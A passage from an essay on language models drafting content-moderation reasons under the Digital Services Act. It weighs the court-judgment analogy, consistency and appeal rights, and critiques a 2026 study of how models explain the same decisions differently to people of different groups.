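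The best reply is that we judge public reasons by whether they support the decision, not by whether they describe how the decision-maker reached it. An appeal court asks whether the reasons in a published judgment support the result under the law. It doesn't investigate the judge's mood, and is rarely concerned with whether a clerk wrote the first draft. By the same standard, if rule 4 covers sweeping remarks about age and the post contains one, the removal is justified, whatever the moderator was thinking.

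This reply works for courts because a court's reasons have consequences.

First, giving a reason commits the forum to applying it in later cases. If the forum removes the pensioner post for generalising about everyone over seventy, it should also remove "Teenagers can't drive, ban them all until twenty-one", or explain the difference. A model that writes a new reason for each verdict isn't held to its earlier reasons unless the forum records them and checks new decisions against them.

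The second is that the losing side can contest them. The reply works only if an appeal can overturn a decision because its stated reason fails. If the forum can answer each objection with a new model-written reason for the same result, the author's appeal will never succeed. Huang accepts that convincing but misleading explanations aren't valid justifications, and suggests that regulators consider a right to contest them.

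The Digital Services Act does more to let users contest a platform's reasons than to hold the platform to those reasons in later decisions. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform, which must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds and can't rely entirely on automation to decide. Users can then go to court or to an independent dispute body, though the body's decisions don't bind the platform. Platforms must apply their rules in an objective and proportionate way, but Article 17 doesn't make the reason given in one statement a precedent for later ones. Outsiders can't easily check whether platforms apply their reasons consistently, because the public database of statements leaves out the posts.

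Consistency matters most when the stated reason is good. The reason for removing the post about the Muslim neighbours' dog may be sound, and a reader can see the unfairness only by comparing that decision with the one about the Baptists.

The court analogy also doesn't remove the "relied on" requirement in Article 17. A platform could meet it by having the model draft a reason first and the moderator remove the post only if that reason is sound. The moderator would then be relying on the reason, but a persuasive draft could also lead them to remove a post wrongly.

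### When some users get fuller reasons

A model might explain decisions better to some people than to others, even if every decision is right. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, on 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a name or other sign of the person's group. Each prompt included the decision, so the model only had to explain it. Veldanda compared the resulting 400 pairs of explanations by computer for length, tone, certainty and register, without human raters.

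Veldanda's main result is that all eight measures differed significantly between groups. But the tests used the size of each difference and ignored its direction. Sizes can't be negative, so almost any variation in wording would give an average above zero. Swapping one Christian name for another might have produced similar gaps, but the study didn't test this.

The effect sizes have the same problem. Veldanda divides the average size of the differences by their standard deviation and gets between 0.46 and 0.86, calling the higher values large. Pure noise with a bell-shaped distribution would give

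√(2/π) ÷ √(1 − 2/π) ≈ 1.32

which is higher than any of them. For certainty, the average gap was 0.0096 on a scale that counts hedging words, weighted by strength, per word of text. "Might" has a weight of 2, so this "large" difference amounts to about one extra "might" in 200 words.

The results that keep the direction are more informative. An asterisk marks differences that were significant before any correction for the number of tests.

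| Comparison | Pairs | Words | Distinct reasons | Reading level (school grades) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* | −0.46 |
| Racial minorities compared with white people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 | −0.14 |
| Older compared with younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 | −0.02 |
| Muslims compared with Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* | +0.58* |

Tone didn't differ significantly in any of these comparisons, and Veldanda gives no directional result for certainty. A platform would worry most about the finding that Muslims got fewer reasons, in slightly harder language, but it comes from only eight scenarios, each run on five models. Four of the 25 directional comparisons in the full set were significant, and one or two would be by chance. The gap in reasons has a p-value of 0.032, so it wouldn't be significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons.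 It is a good reason to run a larger test, ideally on moderation decisions.

The average gap in length was 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. That may be partly an artefact, because Veldanda capped responses at 512 tokens and removed any written-out thinking before measuring them, so if the thinking used most of the limit, little was left for the explanation. Telling Qwen3 and GPT-OSS 120B to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well to everyone, didn't significantly reduce the gaps in length, tone, certainty or register.

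If gaps like these do occur in removal notices, they could lead to unequal outcomes even when the decisions themselves are equal. Suppose a forum wrongly removes 100 posts by Christians and 100 by Muslims. The notices sent to Christians quote the offending words, and 30 of them appeal. Only 20 Muslims appeal, because their notices just name the rule. If half of all appeals succeed, the forum restores 15 posts by Christians and 10 by Muslims. It would also record fewer complaints from Muslims, which could be mistaken for satisfaction.

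The extra 17 words for women may be no advantage, because a longer explanation isn't always better for the person who gets it. Length matters less than whether both notices contain what their recipients need to appeal. Article 17 may help, because it requires a statement to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". A platform that quoted the offending words to one author will struggle to argue that it couldn't do the same for another whose post broke the same rule in the same way.

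Withholding the author's name from the model is an easy precaution, but posts often reveal their authors' religion or age anyway. A fixed form with required fields for the rule, the quoted words and the appeal route would probably help more, even if it made every notice dull.
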